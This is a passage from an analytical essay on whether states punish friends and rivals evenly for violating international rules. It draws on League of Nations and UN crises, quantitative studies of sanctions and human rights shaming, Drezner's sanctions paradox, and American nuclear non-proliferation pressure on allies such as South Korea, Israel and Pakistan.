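The list had some logic, as it covered materials that came mainly from League members, Ristuccia explains in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*. In November a League committee agreed in principle to add oil, coal, iron and steel once conditions made such a ban effective. Its members negotiated an exception for 1,600 wagonloads of Yugoslav lignite, a low-grade coal, but they never applied the additional embargo.

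Oil was the most important omission. The United States was outside the League and produced two thirds of the world's oil, and Strang notes that its shipments to Italy rose fivefold. In February 1936 the League's experts concluded that an oil embargo would work after about three and a half months if every supplier joined, with the United States limiting its sales to their pre-1935 level. If only the participating League members stopped selling, Italy would merely find oil harder to get and more expensive. The expectation of an embargo had already helped raise Italian oil prices by about 41% between June and November 1935.

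Historians still disagree about what an embargo could have achieved. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that it would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week, but he had reason to flatter Hitler and belittle the League. In his working paper, Ristuccia concluded that Italy could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying it, and that a crude oil embargo depended on the United States. The abstract of the published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), puts more emphasis on Italy's vulnerability to an embargo that included residuals, the heavy products left after refining.

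American supplies were only part of the reason for the decision on oil. Strang adds that League members feared an Italian attack and that the French government wanted to preserve its informal military alliance with Italy. When British foreign secretary Anthony Eden proposed an oil embargo again in March 1936, opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it.

The decision to leave the Suez Canal open is easier to interpret, because closing it required no American help. Italian troops and supplies passed through the canal on their way to East Africa, and Britain had forces in Egypt. An 1888 convention guaranteed free passage in war as well as peace, but League members had agreed that the Covenant overrode any conflicting obligations among themselves. The greater obstacle was that Italy would probably have responded with war. British naval commanders expected to win such a war but feared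 losing ships they might later need against Japan or Germany.

#### The Hoare-Laval plan

In December 1935, while the sanctions were in force, the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, agreed on a peace plan that would give Italy large parts of Ethiopia and economic control over much of the south. Ethiopia would receive access to the sea in return. Ethiopia's delegate had told the Assembly in October that the country would accept nothing that offered "a premium to its aggressor".

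French newspapers published the plan almost immediately. The British public was outraged, and Hoare resigned on 18 December. The sanctions continued, but Mussolini now had good reason to doubt that Britain and France would tighten them. After Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, both governments had even more reason to want Italy back as a partner. The Ethiopian emperor went into exile in May, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

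Ristuccia argues that Britain and France had to choose between the League and Italy, and lost both by trying to keep both. This seems right. The case also shows that friendship can affect enforcement without preventing it. Italy faced much heavier sanctions than Japan had, although Britain and France valued Italy more as a partner. But they withheld the measures most likely to stop the invasion, partly to avoid war and partly to preserve that partnership.

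### The expulsion of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. On 14 December, the League's Assembly found it guilty of aggression and the Council expelled it, making it the only member the League ever expelled. The Soviet Union was a rival of the League's leading members, Britain and France. It had signed a pact with Germany in August, and they had been at war with Germany since September.

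The League expelled the Soviet Union quickly, but this was not a heavy penalty, since the Soviet Union had already refused to attend the debate and the League imposed no trade sanctions. Members sent Finland some aid. Britain and France planned a military expedition, though it would also have given them control of the Swedish iron ore that Germany needed. Finland made peace before they could send the expedition.

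The Office of the Historian records that China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained in the Council vote. China abstained even though it had been the victim in Manchuria and might have been expected to support strict enforcement. It was at war with Japan again, and the Soviet Union was its main supplier of weapons.

### Korea, 1950

The Security Council could act in Korea only because the Soviet Union, which held a veto, was absent. The Soviets had been boycotting Council meetings since January 1950 because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat after losing the mainland to the Communists.

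North Korea, a Soviet client, invaded South Korea on 25 June. Two days later the Council recommended that members help the South repel the attack, and in July it asked them to place their forces under American command. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, but most of the soldiers were South Korean or American. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could veto further measures. In November the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, adopted a procedure that let it recommend action when a veto blocked the Council.

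The Assembly used its new role after China entered the war. In February 1951 it found that China had committed aggression, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods, including oil. The United States, the leading oil producer, had stayed out of the sanctions on Italy in 1935 but led the enforcement of this embargo.

Korea shows that a collective organisation can support a major military response to aggression, but it is weak evidence on whether states enforce agreements evenly. North Korea was a client of the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, so realists and Wilsonians would both have expected the United States to act. *Collective Security Reexamined*, written during the war, notes that South Korea's interests diverged from the UN's once an armistice was near. The South Korean government wanted to fight on and unify the country, while most of its defenders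 wanted to stop.

### Suez and Hungary, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. British and French investors held most of its shares. Britain, France and Israel secretly planned to take the canal by force. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October. Britain and France then demanded that both sides withdraw from the canal, bombed Egyptian airfields when Egypt refused, and landed troops on 5 and 6 November, claiming that they were there to separate the combatants.

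The United States took the matter to the Security Council, where Britain and France vetoed its draft resolution. The General Assembly then called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. The three attackers voted against, joined only by Australia and New Zealand, two of Britain's closest allies.

Britain needed dollars to defend the pound, which was under heavy pressure. The United States opposed a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and delayed emergency oil supplies, even though the fighting had blocked the canal and Syrians had sabotaged an important pipeline. British gold and dollar reserves fell by $279 million in November, to just under $2 billion. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, and France reluctantly followed. France was less exposed because it had arranged its own IMF credit in October, but it could not easily continue fighting without Britain.

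The pressure continued after the fighting ended. The United States supported large-scale financial help for Britain only after Britain promised in early December to withdraw its troops, and the IMF then approved $1.3 billion. In February 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that the UN might have to put pressure on Israel, despite opposition from leaders of both parties in Congress. Israel resisted withdrawing until March.

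Soviet troops entered Budapest in force on 4 November to crush an uprising against Communist rule. They killed some 2,500 Hungarians, and about 200,000 people fled the country. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution. The General Assembly voted 50 to 8, with 15 abstentions, to call on it to withdraw, but no government imposed a penalty comparable to the pressure on Britain. Egypt and India abstained, though both had condemned the attack on Egypt, so the United States was not alone in responding differently to the two invasions.

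#### Why the United States punished its allies

In the same week, the United States forced two of its most important allies out of Egypt but did little more than condemn its main rival. This is the opposite of what one would expect if states simply favoured friends over rivals. Eisenhower had said on 31 October that there could be no law with "one code of international conduct for those who oppose us" and another for friends. A liberal can fairly treat this as evidence that concern for rules, or at least for the American reputation for upholding them, affected the decision.

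Eisenhower did not apply the principle consistently. His administration had helped overthrow the government of Guatemala in 1954. Over Suez, he was also angry that Britain and France had deceived him, and he feared that supporting them would drive Arab and newly independent states towards the Soviet Union.

Realists can therefore answer that the allies were harming American interests, so Suez is weaker evidence against their theory than the later embargo on Turkey.

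The difference in leverage was at least as important. Suppose reversing the invasion of Hungary was worth 10 to the United States and reversing the invasion of Egypt only 5. If sanctions raised the chance of a Soviet withdrawal by 2 percentage points, their expected benefit was 0.2. If financial pressure raised the chance of a British withdrawal by 80 points, its expected benefit was 4. These figures are invented, but the United States did have much more leverage over Britain. The Soviet Union traded little with the West, had nuclear weapons and regarded control of Hungary as vital. Britain needed American money and oil, so the United States could hurt it simply by withholding help.

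Punishing Britain also did fairly little harm to the United States. Britain repaired relations within months because it had no other ally that could replace American protection. France instead became more determined to have its own nuclear weapons as a result of the crisis.

### Comparing the cases

| Violator | Relation to the main enforcers | Strength | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1923 | Wartime ally of Britain and France | Great power | Diplomatic pressure to leave; the victim paid |
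| Greece, 1925 | No close patron | Weak | Had to withdraw and pay compensation |
| Japan, 1931–1933 | Former ally of Britain | Great power, hard to reach | Condemnation and non-recognition |
| Paraguay, 1935 | Distant | Weak | Arms embargo |
| Italy, 1935–1936 | Partner against Germany | Great power, short of fuel and currency | Broad sanctions, but not on oil |
| Soviet Union, 1939 | Partner of their enemy | Great power | Expulsion |
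| North Korea, 1950 | Client of a rival | Weak, with strong backers | War |
| Britain and France, 1956 | Close allies | Strong, but Britain depended on American money | Financial pressure until withdrawal |
| Soviet Union, 1956 | Main rival | Nuclear-armed superpower | Condemnation |

The nine cases show that states do not always unite against an aggressor, nor do they always punish rivals and spare friends. They cannot show how much friendship matters on average, because the violators also differed in strength, distance and the threat they posed. None was a weak, close ally of the main enforcers, the kind of case that would best separate the effect of friendship from that of strength.

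Other crises also affected how governments responded. Many League members wanted to act against Italy in 1935 because they had failed to act against Japan, and Eisenhower had to decide about Suez while he was condemning Soviet conduct in Hungary. Without those other crises, the same governments might have been more willing to excuse a friendly state.

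## What the data on sanctions and condemnation show

Researchers have estimated the average effect of friendship by comparing thousands of decisions by governments to sanction or criticise one another, controlling statistically for other differences, such as the kind of violation. Most find that governments go easier on their friends, though often only modestly. For economic sanctions, the political scientist Jennifer Erickson found the opposite.

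### Arms embargoes and economic sanctions

Erickson's *Punishing the Violators?* (2019) covers 22 governments that could impose penalties, 189 possible targets and six security norms, including those on interstate war, nuclear weapons, terrorism and human rights. For each pair of countries in each year, such as France and Iraq in 1995, she recorded whether the possible target was violating a norm and whether the other state had an arms embargo (1990 to 2010) or economic sanctions (1990 to 2005) against it. She then estimated how the chance of a penalty changed with factors such as an alliance between the two.

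Most of the time, states imposed no penalty. When the possible target was in an interstate conflict, 92% of country-pair years had no arms embargo and 72% had no economic sanctions. States pursuing nuclear weapons faced penalties more often, in about 38% of country-pair years.

The figures for conflict probably make enforcement look weaker than it was. A state can be in a conflict because another state attacked it, and nobody should expect outsiders to punish the victim. The number of country pairs is also larger than the number of separate decisions. If the European Union adopts one embargo and keeps it for five years, the data record a penalty by each member in the sample in each of those years.

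Alliances were associated with fewer arms embargoes against states that were in conflict or pursuing nuclear weapons, but with more economic sanctions. This suggests that alliances do not simply protect violators, since both penalties would then have been rarer.

One explanation is that an arms embargo on an ally also weakens the government that imposes it. The two may expect to fight together, use the same equipment and share bases, so depriving the ally of spare parts weakens their common defence. Economic sanctions, such as suspending a trade preference or a loan, need not reduce the number of aircraft the ally can fly. Allies also tend to have more economic ties that a government can threaten to cut.

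The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset (TIES), which covers 1945 to 2005, includes many trade disputes, which are common between allies. If a government sanctions an ally over steel in the same year that the ally is fighting a war, a researcher who matches sanctions to wars only by year could mistake the trade sanction for a response to the war. To rule this out, the researcher has to check why the government imposed each sanction.

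Erickson measured human rights violations with reports from the US State Department, and the United States itself often imposes sanctions. Ratings based on Amnesty International's reports gave much the same results. Her measure of terrorism is harder to check this way because it relies partly on a State Department list, which may leave out friends of the United States.

Erickson argues that enforcement depends on whether governments have norms about enforcing norms. They may all agree that invading a neighbour is wrong without expecting one another to impose sanctions on the invader. In that case, a government that spares a friend loses little standing, because nobody thought it had a duty to act. The higher rate of penalties over nuclear weapons fits this argument, since states have stronger expectations about responding to nuclear proliferation. But a new nuclear weapons programme also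 threatens the most powerful states more directly than most distant wars do, which could also explain the higher rate.

Governments seem to apply penalties fairly reliably once they have adopted them. Erickson found in earlier work that arms embargoes reduced arms exports on average, although exporters had money to lose and no formal system held them to account. Favouritism may therefore affect whether governments agree to an embargo more than whether they keep to it.

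### Breaches of democratic rules

Regional organisations often promise to defend democracy among their members. They are a useful test of whether states enforce agreements evenly, because the members are usually neighbours and trading partners, and many are allies.

In *Who Is Punished*, Donno (2010) compiled data on how regional organisations responded to electoral misconduct in Latin America and the postcommunist countries. The organisations were less likely to act against states of high geopolitical importance and more likely to act when election observers were present. The observers' reports also affected the kind of penalty. Donno argues that published evidence puts pressure on members that would rather do nothing.

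This supports the institutionalist claim that shared information helps enforcement. Observers would also reduce unevenness in enforcement if they raised the chance of a penalty more in important countries than in unimportant ones. If they raised it equally everywhere, important countries would keep their advantage. Observers do not go to countries at random, however, and may be more likely to visit those whose elections were already attracting attention, so some of their apparent effect could come from that attention.

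"Geopolitical importance" is also broader than friendship. A government may hesitate to punish an ally, a country with a large army or a country with a pipeline running through it. Donno's result shows that interests compete with the rule, but not which of these interests protects the violator.

Regional organisations sometimes punish their own members. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras within a week of the 2009 coup. *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* (Hellquist and Palestini, 2020) argues that such sanctions both reflect and shape competing norms about how to protect democracy. If an organisation suspends one member after a coup but ignores another's rigged election, it may be favouring the second member, or its governments may object to coups much more than to rigged elections.

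African regional organisations provide some evidence for the second explanation. *Not Free or Credible*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, describes them as reluctant to condemn leaders who undermine elections gradually, because other leaders care more about the stability of political elites than about democracy. They are harsher towards leaders who destabilise their neighbours. In 2017 the West African organisation ECOWAS helped force out the Gambian president, Yahya Jammeh, after he refused to accept an election defeat. His erratic conduct had already embarrassed the region, and The Gambia was small enough for its neighbours to threaten with troops. Low stakes and weak sympathy for the rule explain the usual leniency better than personal or diplomatic friendship.

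### Condemnation at the United Nations

Criticism of another government's human rights record is rarely enforcement by itself, but it can have material consequences, and researchers can observe it far more often than sanctions.

James Lebovic and Erik Voeten studied which countries the UN Commission on Human Rights singled out between 1977 and 2001. In *The Politics of Shame* (2006), they found that during the Cold War, a government's political ties, power and membership of the Commission strongly influenced how the Commission treated it. After the Cold War, these factors mattered less and the government's human rights record mattered more.

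That finding is about averages, so individual governments could still escape condemnation. In the 1990s China repeatedly avoided a vote on its record at the UN Commission on Human Rights by winning motions to take no action. In 2005 Secretary-General Kofi Annan complained that states were joining the Commission to protect themselves from criticism or to criticise others, and the UN replaced it the next year.

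Lebovic and Voeten later found that condemnation by the Commission was followed by a large fall in lending by the World Bank and other multilateral institutions, but not in total aid from individual governments. They suggest that lenders inferred from a condemnation that a government had a bad record and too few friends to block the vote. Having friends on the Commission could therefore protect a government's access to loans as well as save it from embarrassment. Donor governments had their own reasons to continue giving aid, which the vote did not change.

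The Commission's successor, the Human Rights Council, runs the Universal Periodic Review. Every UN member is reviewed in turn, in an order decided by lot, and any other member can make recommendations. The state under review says publicly which recommendations it accepts. Researchers therefore have a record of what each government said to each of the others, and how the others answered.

In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Voeten graded 41,066 of these recommendations from 1 to 3. Grade 1 was praise or a request for minimal change, grade 2 was general encouragement, and grade 3 was a demand for changed behaviour. States accepted 96% of grade 1 recommendations, 84% of grade 2 and 56% of grade 3.

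Political closeness is measured here by how similarly two governments voted in the UN General Assembly. Recommendations were on average 0.13 points milder when closeness was one standard deviation (the typical spread between pairs of countries) higher, and 0.04 points milder when the two countries had a formal alliance. These estimates account for differences between the two countries' human rights records, whether they belong to the same region, and each country's fixed characteristics.

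The differences are fairly small on a scale from 1 to 3. Friendly states also criticised each other quite often. Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind from the target's military allies and 339 from its arms suppliers.

Some reviews were still very lenient. When Tunisia, then a dictatorship, came up for review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated it. Japan, one of its aid donors, called it a model of democracy. France, a donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and free expression.

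Arms buyers were gentler with their suppliers, but suppliers were not noticeably gentler with their buyers. One would expect warm feelings to produce leniency in both directions, so it seems to come at least partly from dependence, because a buyer has more to lose from an angry supplier than the supplier has from an angry buyer.

#### Do governments listen more to their friends?

Terman and Voeten also found that states were more likely to accept recommendations from governments close to them. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness raised the chance of acceptance by about six percentage points, and by about eight points for the most demanding recommendations. Arms buyers were also more likely to accept what their suppliers recommended. The evidence was weaker for formal alliances and mixed for aid.

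The proposed explanation is that criticism from a friend is a more credible warning that the relationship may suffer, because a friend has little reason to criticise unless it cares about the issue. A government expects its enemies to criticise it whatever it does, and can tell its citizens that their criticism is malicious. In UChicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, Terman gives the pessimistic side of this argument, that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work.

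Another possible explanation is that a friendly government knows, or finds out in private, which demands the state under review is ready to accept. Two recommendations to change behaviour can also differ greatly in how much change they involve, and a three-point scale would not show the difference. Terman and Voeten compare recommendations on the same broad issue, which helps, but they can't observe private talks.

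Governments also fail to carry out many of the recommendations they accept. UPR Info, a non-profit organisation that monitors the reviews, found that governments had fully or partly carried out 48% of accepted recommendations about two and a half years later, compared with 19% of those they had not accepted. But governments may accept mainly what they already plan to do. Schmidt (2025) used the lottery that sets the order of reviews to study their effects, and argues that governments take some visible steps to hold abusers accountable while trying to make future abuses harder to uncover.

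Even if friends have more influence, it may not make up for their leniency. Suppose a state under review accepts 60% of the 10 demanding recommendations a friendly government makes and 52% of the 15 an unfriendly government makes. The friendly government has obtained 6 promises and the unfriendly one about 8.

### The sanctions paradox

The political scientist Daniel Drezner had made a similar argument about sanctions in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998). He assumed that governments consider the conflicts they expect later as well as the present dispute. Using a simple game-theoretic model, he showed that a government that expects frequent conflict with another state will be more willing to sanction it, but that state will be less willing to give in.

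Suppose the target would lose 6 from sanctions. An ally does not expect the government threatening them to use a concession against it later, so it expects to lose only 1 by making a concession worth 1, and will concede up to 6 to avoid the sanctions. A rival fears that every concession will weaken it in the next dispute, so it expects to lose 3 by making the same concession, and will concede no more than 2.

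The government that imposes the sanctions also has different incentives with allies and rivals. If the sanctions cost it 2 and an ally refuses to give in, it has lost 2. But it may welcome damage to a rival. If it values each unit of the rival's loss at half a unit, the rival's loss of 6 is worth 3 to it, and it gains 1 overall without any concession. A government can therefore rationally sanction a rival even if it expects the sanctions to fail.

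*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) tested the argument with statistics and with case studies of Russia's pressure on other former Soviet republics and American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation in Korea. It concluded that states often sanction adversaries but rarely win concessions from them, whereas they seldom sanction allies but can win significant concessions when they do. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, who compiled another widely used record of sanctions, also found that friends give in more often than adversaries.

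Oddly, the government imposing sanctions tends to do best when it cares least about its reputation or about who gains more. A target can concede more when it does not expect the government to exploit the concession. This complicates the institutionalist argument for punishing violators to gain a reputation as an enforcer, since visibly caring about toughness may make the target hold out longer.

#### Counting threats as well as sanctions

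If allies give in more easily, many disputes with them should end before any sanctions begin. Like Thompson, Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful coercion should succeed at the threat stage. The invented example below applies this to 100 violations by rivals and 100 equally serious violations by allies.

| | Rivals | Allies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations | 100 | 100 |
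| Government threatens sanctions | 50 | 30 |
| Violator gives in to the threat | 5 | 20 |
| Government imposes sanctions | 45 | 10 |
| Violator gives in to the sanctions | 5 | 6 |

The government looks 4.5 times as strict with rivals as with allies if a researcher counts only sanctions, but about 1.7 times as strict if the researcher counts threats. It also gets allies to reverse 26 violations, compared with 10 for rivals. Counting only sanctions therefore exaggerates the government's leniency toward allies, though the government still ignores 70 violations by allies and 50 by rivals.

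TIES records threats as well as sanctions, which reduces the problem, but it can miss private threats, which are probably more common between allies. Governments may also demand less when they threaten privately. If a government lets an ally settle a dispute by withdrawing some of its troops but requires a rival to withdraw all of them, a count of concessions will make the government look stricter with the ally than it was.

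A government will usually threaten an ally only when it has unusual leverage and cares a great deal about the outcome, so the cases it avoids are probably harder. The higher success rate against allies therefore does not show that the government could have corrected the violations it ignored. Drezner's paradox is a good reason to doubt simple counts of sanctions, but it does not justify assuming that governments apply private pressure wherever there are no sanctions.

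Researchers also disagree about what governments want from sanctions. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions*, argue that the literature has not convincingly explained why states use them. A government may sanction a rival to enforce a rule, to please voters or to weaken the rival, and only the first motive reflects concern for the rule.

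### Would the public punish an ally?

The 1975 American arms embargo on Turkey showed that domestic pressure can make a government punish an ally against its own leaders' wishes. Survey experiments can test how much pressure voters are likely to apply. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers.

For a 2020 article, Tobias Heinrich and Yoshiharu Kobayashi asked people about giving aid to "nasty" regimes, which abused human rights or rigged elections. Respondents strongly disliked the idea but also valued the policy benefits that the aid could buy. They disliked it much less if the donor government engaged more with the regime. This suggests that a leader who wants to protect a useful partner can calm voters by promising to raise the matter with it, whether or not the talks achieve anything.

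Alliances can also create a sense of obligation. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found in 2021 that Americans were more willing to go to war for a country under attack if it was a formal ally. Their respondents were deciding whether to help a victim, though, and might feel no such obligation to an ally that had attacked someone else.

Recent polling suggests that public support for an ally has limits. In a Quinnipiac University poll in August 2025, 60% of American voters opposed sending Israel more military aid for its war with Hamas, and 32% supported it. Most Republicans were in favour, so support depended on party as well as on the alliance. Opposing more aid is a weaker position than supporting sanctions, and some voters may have wanted to save money or stay out of the war rather than punish Israel.

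Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2019) found that human rights criticism was more likely to make Chinese citizens defend their government when the criticism came from a geopolitical rival. This fits Terman and Voeten's claim that the same criticism has different effects depending on who makes it.

A better test of public favouritism would describe the same violation to every respondent and randomly vary whether the violator was an ally or a rival, weak or strong, and whether its conduct threatened the respondent's country. Respondents should also learn what they would have to give up to punish the violator, because people find it easy to support equal treatment when a survey asks them to sacrifice nothing.

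### Separating friendship from strength and stakes

Unlike the League and UN crises, data on foreign aid include many weak states that are close partners of the enforcer. Richard Nielsen (2013) examined aid to 118 developing countries between 1981 and 2004 and found that donors responded differently to similar human rights violations. Donors were more likely to cut aid when the recipient was not a close political partner, when its violations harmed the donor, and when the violations were widely publicized.

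Most recipients were much weaker than their donors, so fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain why donors spared their political partners. Nielsen's results are therefore better evidence of favouritism than most studies of sanctions. Terman and Voeten's results also suggest favouritism, since strength does little to explain why a government would soften a recommendation to a weak friend. Neither study shows that governments spare friends out of loyalty. They may do so out of self-interest, since a donor that cuts a partner's aid could lose votes at the UN or access to a port.

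Nielsen also found that the donor's own stakes mattered, separately from friendship. The West African response to Jammeh fits this, as does the higher rate of penalties that Erickson found for nuclear programmes. Publicity matters too, because a government finds it harder to ignore a friend's violation when its own voters have read about it. This helps explain Donno's result for election observers and gives institutionalists some support.

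The evidence on strength is weaker. In TIES, states or coalitions with less combined power than their target imposed 21% of sanctions, so a violator's greater strength does not always deter them. But that figure leaves out strong violators that nobody tried to punish. Strong states also tend to have more allies and more trade, so if others seldom punish them, the reason may be fear, friendship or reluctance to lose a large market. Researchers cannot use aid data to separate these reasons, because the strongest states do not receive aid.

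## Nuclear weapons: public penalties for rivals, private pressure on allies

Both friends and rivals of the United States have tried to build nuclear weapons, and most governments take the emergence of a new nuclear-armed state seriously. This makes it easier to tell whether a state was treated leniently because it was a friend or because little was at stake. Declassified American documents also record private threats that may not appear in sanctions data.

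### What the treaty forbids and who responds

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not break it by building weapons, though other governments often treated their programmes as violations of a general norm.

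The treaty sets no penalties. Under the agency's Statute, as Goldschmidt (2009) explains in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report a problem to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and must report the matter to the UN Security Council, but the Statute sets no deadline for the report. No state has a veto on the board, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states all have one in the Security Council.

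### Who faced sanctions

Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* examines how governments responded to states that sought or had nuclear weapons. Its main analysis covers 30,652 country-pair years from 1957 to 2001, each pairing a possible enforcer with a possible target in one year. Governments threatened or imposed sanctions in only about 0.6% of them.

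In all four of Kaplow's statistical models of sanctions, governments were less likely to sanction states that voted like them in the UN General Assembly. A one-point rise in his measure of similarity was associated with 40% to 60% lower odds of sanctions. The models accounted for differences such as how advanced the nuclear programme was, so this is evidence of leniency towards friends.

The results for alliances are weaker. Having a nuclear-armed ally significantly lowered the odds of sanctions in one model, by about 41%, but had no clear effect in the other three. Kaplow recorded whether the target had any nuclear-armed ally, including one hostile to the enforcer. If North Korea's alliance with China made sanctions against it less likely, for example, that would reflect fear of China more than friendship with North Korea.

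The odds of facing sanctions were roughly four to eight times as high for NPT members as for non-members. This fits the liberal view that breaking a promise makes punishment more likely. But states that had joined a larger share of the other nuclear agreements open to them were less likely to face sanctions. Kaplow suggests that governments see such states as easier to persuade and less dangerous if they get the bomb. If he is right, some apparent favouritism reflects a judgement that the violation poses less of a threat. *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter in his later book *Signing Away the Bomb*, again finds that violators with more ties to the non-proliferation system face less costly enforcement.

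Kaplow counted threats as well as sanctions, but only those meant to deny the target strategic materials, so his figures probably understate private pressure on allies over military aid or protection.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1975 American officials concluded that South Korea was working towards a nuclear weapon. The United States was its military protector and biggest trading partner. Washington made loans for South Korea's nuclear industry conditional on joining the NPT, and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid and to restrict its security guarantees, according to Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, which draws on declassified documents. South Korea ratified the treaty that year. In January 1976 it suspended talks on buying a French reprocessing plant, which could have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, and in December it suspended the weapons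 programme.

The United States avoided official public criticism of South Korea. It spoke privately to possible suppliers and let officials leak some information to newspapers.

American officials had selfish reasons to act. They feared that a South Korean bomb would alarm Japan and lead the Soviet Union or China to promise North Korea nuclear support. In the enforcement calculation, stopping this ally had a high benefit and a high chance of success. Because South Korea gave in, the United States never had to damage the alliance by carrying out its threats. Realists can easily explain this case, although it contradicts a simple prediction that states excuse their friends.

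Taiwan received similar treatment. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to stop work on reprocessing, but some nuclear weapons research continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. The Reagan administration then made Taiwan close a research reactor that could produce plutonium. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and nuclear fuel, although their defence treaty had ended in 1980.

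Private pressure did not stop all suspicious work in either place. South Korean scientists secretly ran a plutonium separation experiment in 1982, less than six years after their government suspended its weapons programme. The government later said it had not known about the experiment.

### Why successful threats leave few traces

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have been better at deterring new nuclear weapons programmes than at ending existing ones. States that depend on the United States have the most to lose, so they tend to give up early or never start. Most states that go ahead expect to withstand the penalties, which makes sanctions look ineffective.

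Suppose ten states want nuclear weapons, and American sanctions would force six of them to stop. If all six foresee this, they will not start a programme. The United States will then sanction only the other four and fail each time, although the threat of sanctions has prevented six programmes.

According to Miller, the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when the United States began to impose them regularly under new laws. CNAS (2019), an American research institute, also credits these laws, which required penalties for countries that violated non-proliferation norms. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that states with nuclear energy programmes have more to lose from non-proliferation sanctions, partly because many rely on foreign reactors and fuel.

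If Miller is right, American policy may restrain dependent allies more than it restrains rivals, even though it punishes allies less often in public. His argument is about dependence, so a friendly state that can manage without American help may be as hard to stop as a rival.

It is difficult to show how many programmes the threats prevented, because an ally that never started one may have feared sanctions, trusted the American promise of protection that many allies have, or had no interest in the bomb. South Korea is stronger evidence because it suspended an existing programme under documented pressure.

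### Israel, Pakistan and India

#### Israel

The United States tried to stop Israel from building nuclear weapons in the 1960s. According to Carnegie and Carson, Washington threatened to reduce its support for Israel and offered security guarantees and aid, but by 1969 American officials believed that Israel had a weapon. In September that year, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding, which historians have reconstructed from surrounding documents. Israel would not test a weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT.

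Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, feared that if the public learned of an Israeli bomb, Arab states would seek Soviet protection or weapons of their own. The understanding therefore had a non-proliferation purpose, but it let Israel keep its weapons, whereas South Korea had to suspend its programme before it had any.

Kissinger also wrote that the United States could not control Israel's programme and "may not want to try to", which suggests that limited leverage was only part of the explanation. The United States had some leverage as a growing supplier of advanced arms, but Nixon was unwilling to use all of it. Israel was a useful partner against Soviet-backed states and had strong support in Congress. It also regarded the weapons as vital to its survival, so even a severe threat might have failed.

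#### Pakistan

American policy towards Pakistan changed with Washington's need for its help. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979 because of Pakistan's secret work on uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for supplying the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the penalty, and the Reagan administration arranged $3.2 billion in aid over six years.

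A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so through 1989, despite growing evidence that Pakistan was very close to having one. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush did not make the certification, and most aid stopped again. The United States also withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for.

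Pakistan is the clearest evidence that friendship, or at least usefulness, protected a violator. It remained weak compared with the United States, and its nuclear programme became more dangerous during the years of leniency. The programme's progress by 1990 gave Bush a separate reason to act, but it cannot explain why the United States resumed aid in 1981, although Pakistan was still enriching uranium.

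Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, find that the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons. When this failed, it made deals to prevent tests, public declarations, further steps towards usable weapons or the transfer of nuclear materials. This usefully corrects the idea that the United States simply ignored the three countries, but such deals require much less of a violator than disarmament would. A review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes the same deals less favourably, as turning a blind eye to friendly states that did not test.

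The limits sometimes failed. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so leniency towards Pakistan, a useful partner, also helped rivals' nuclear programmes.

#### India

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and other countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict nuclear exports. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after they tested weapons in 1998. It lifted most of these in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help after the September 11 attacks.

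In September 2008, after intense American lobbying, the suppliers' group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with states that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspection and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption but did not get one.

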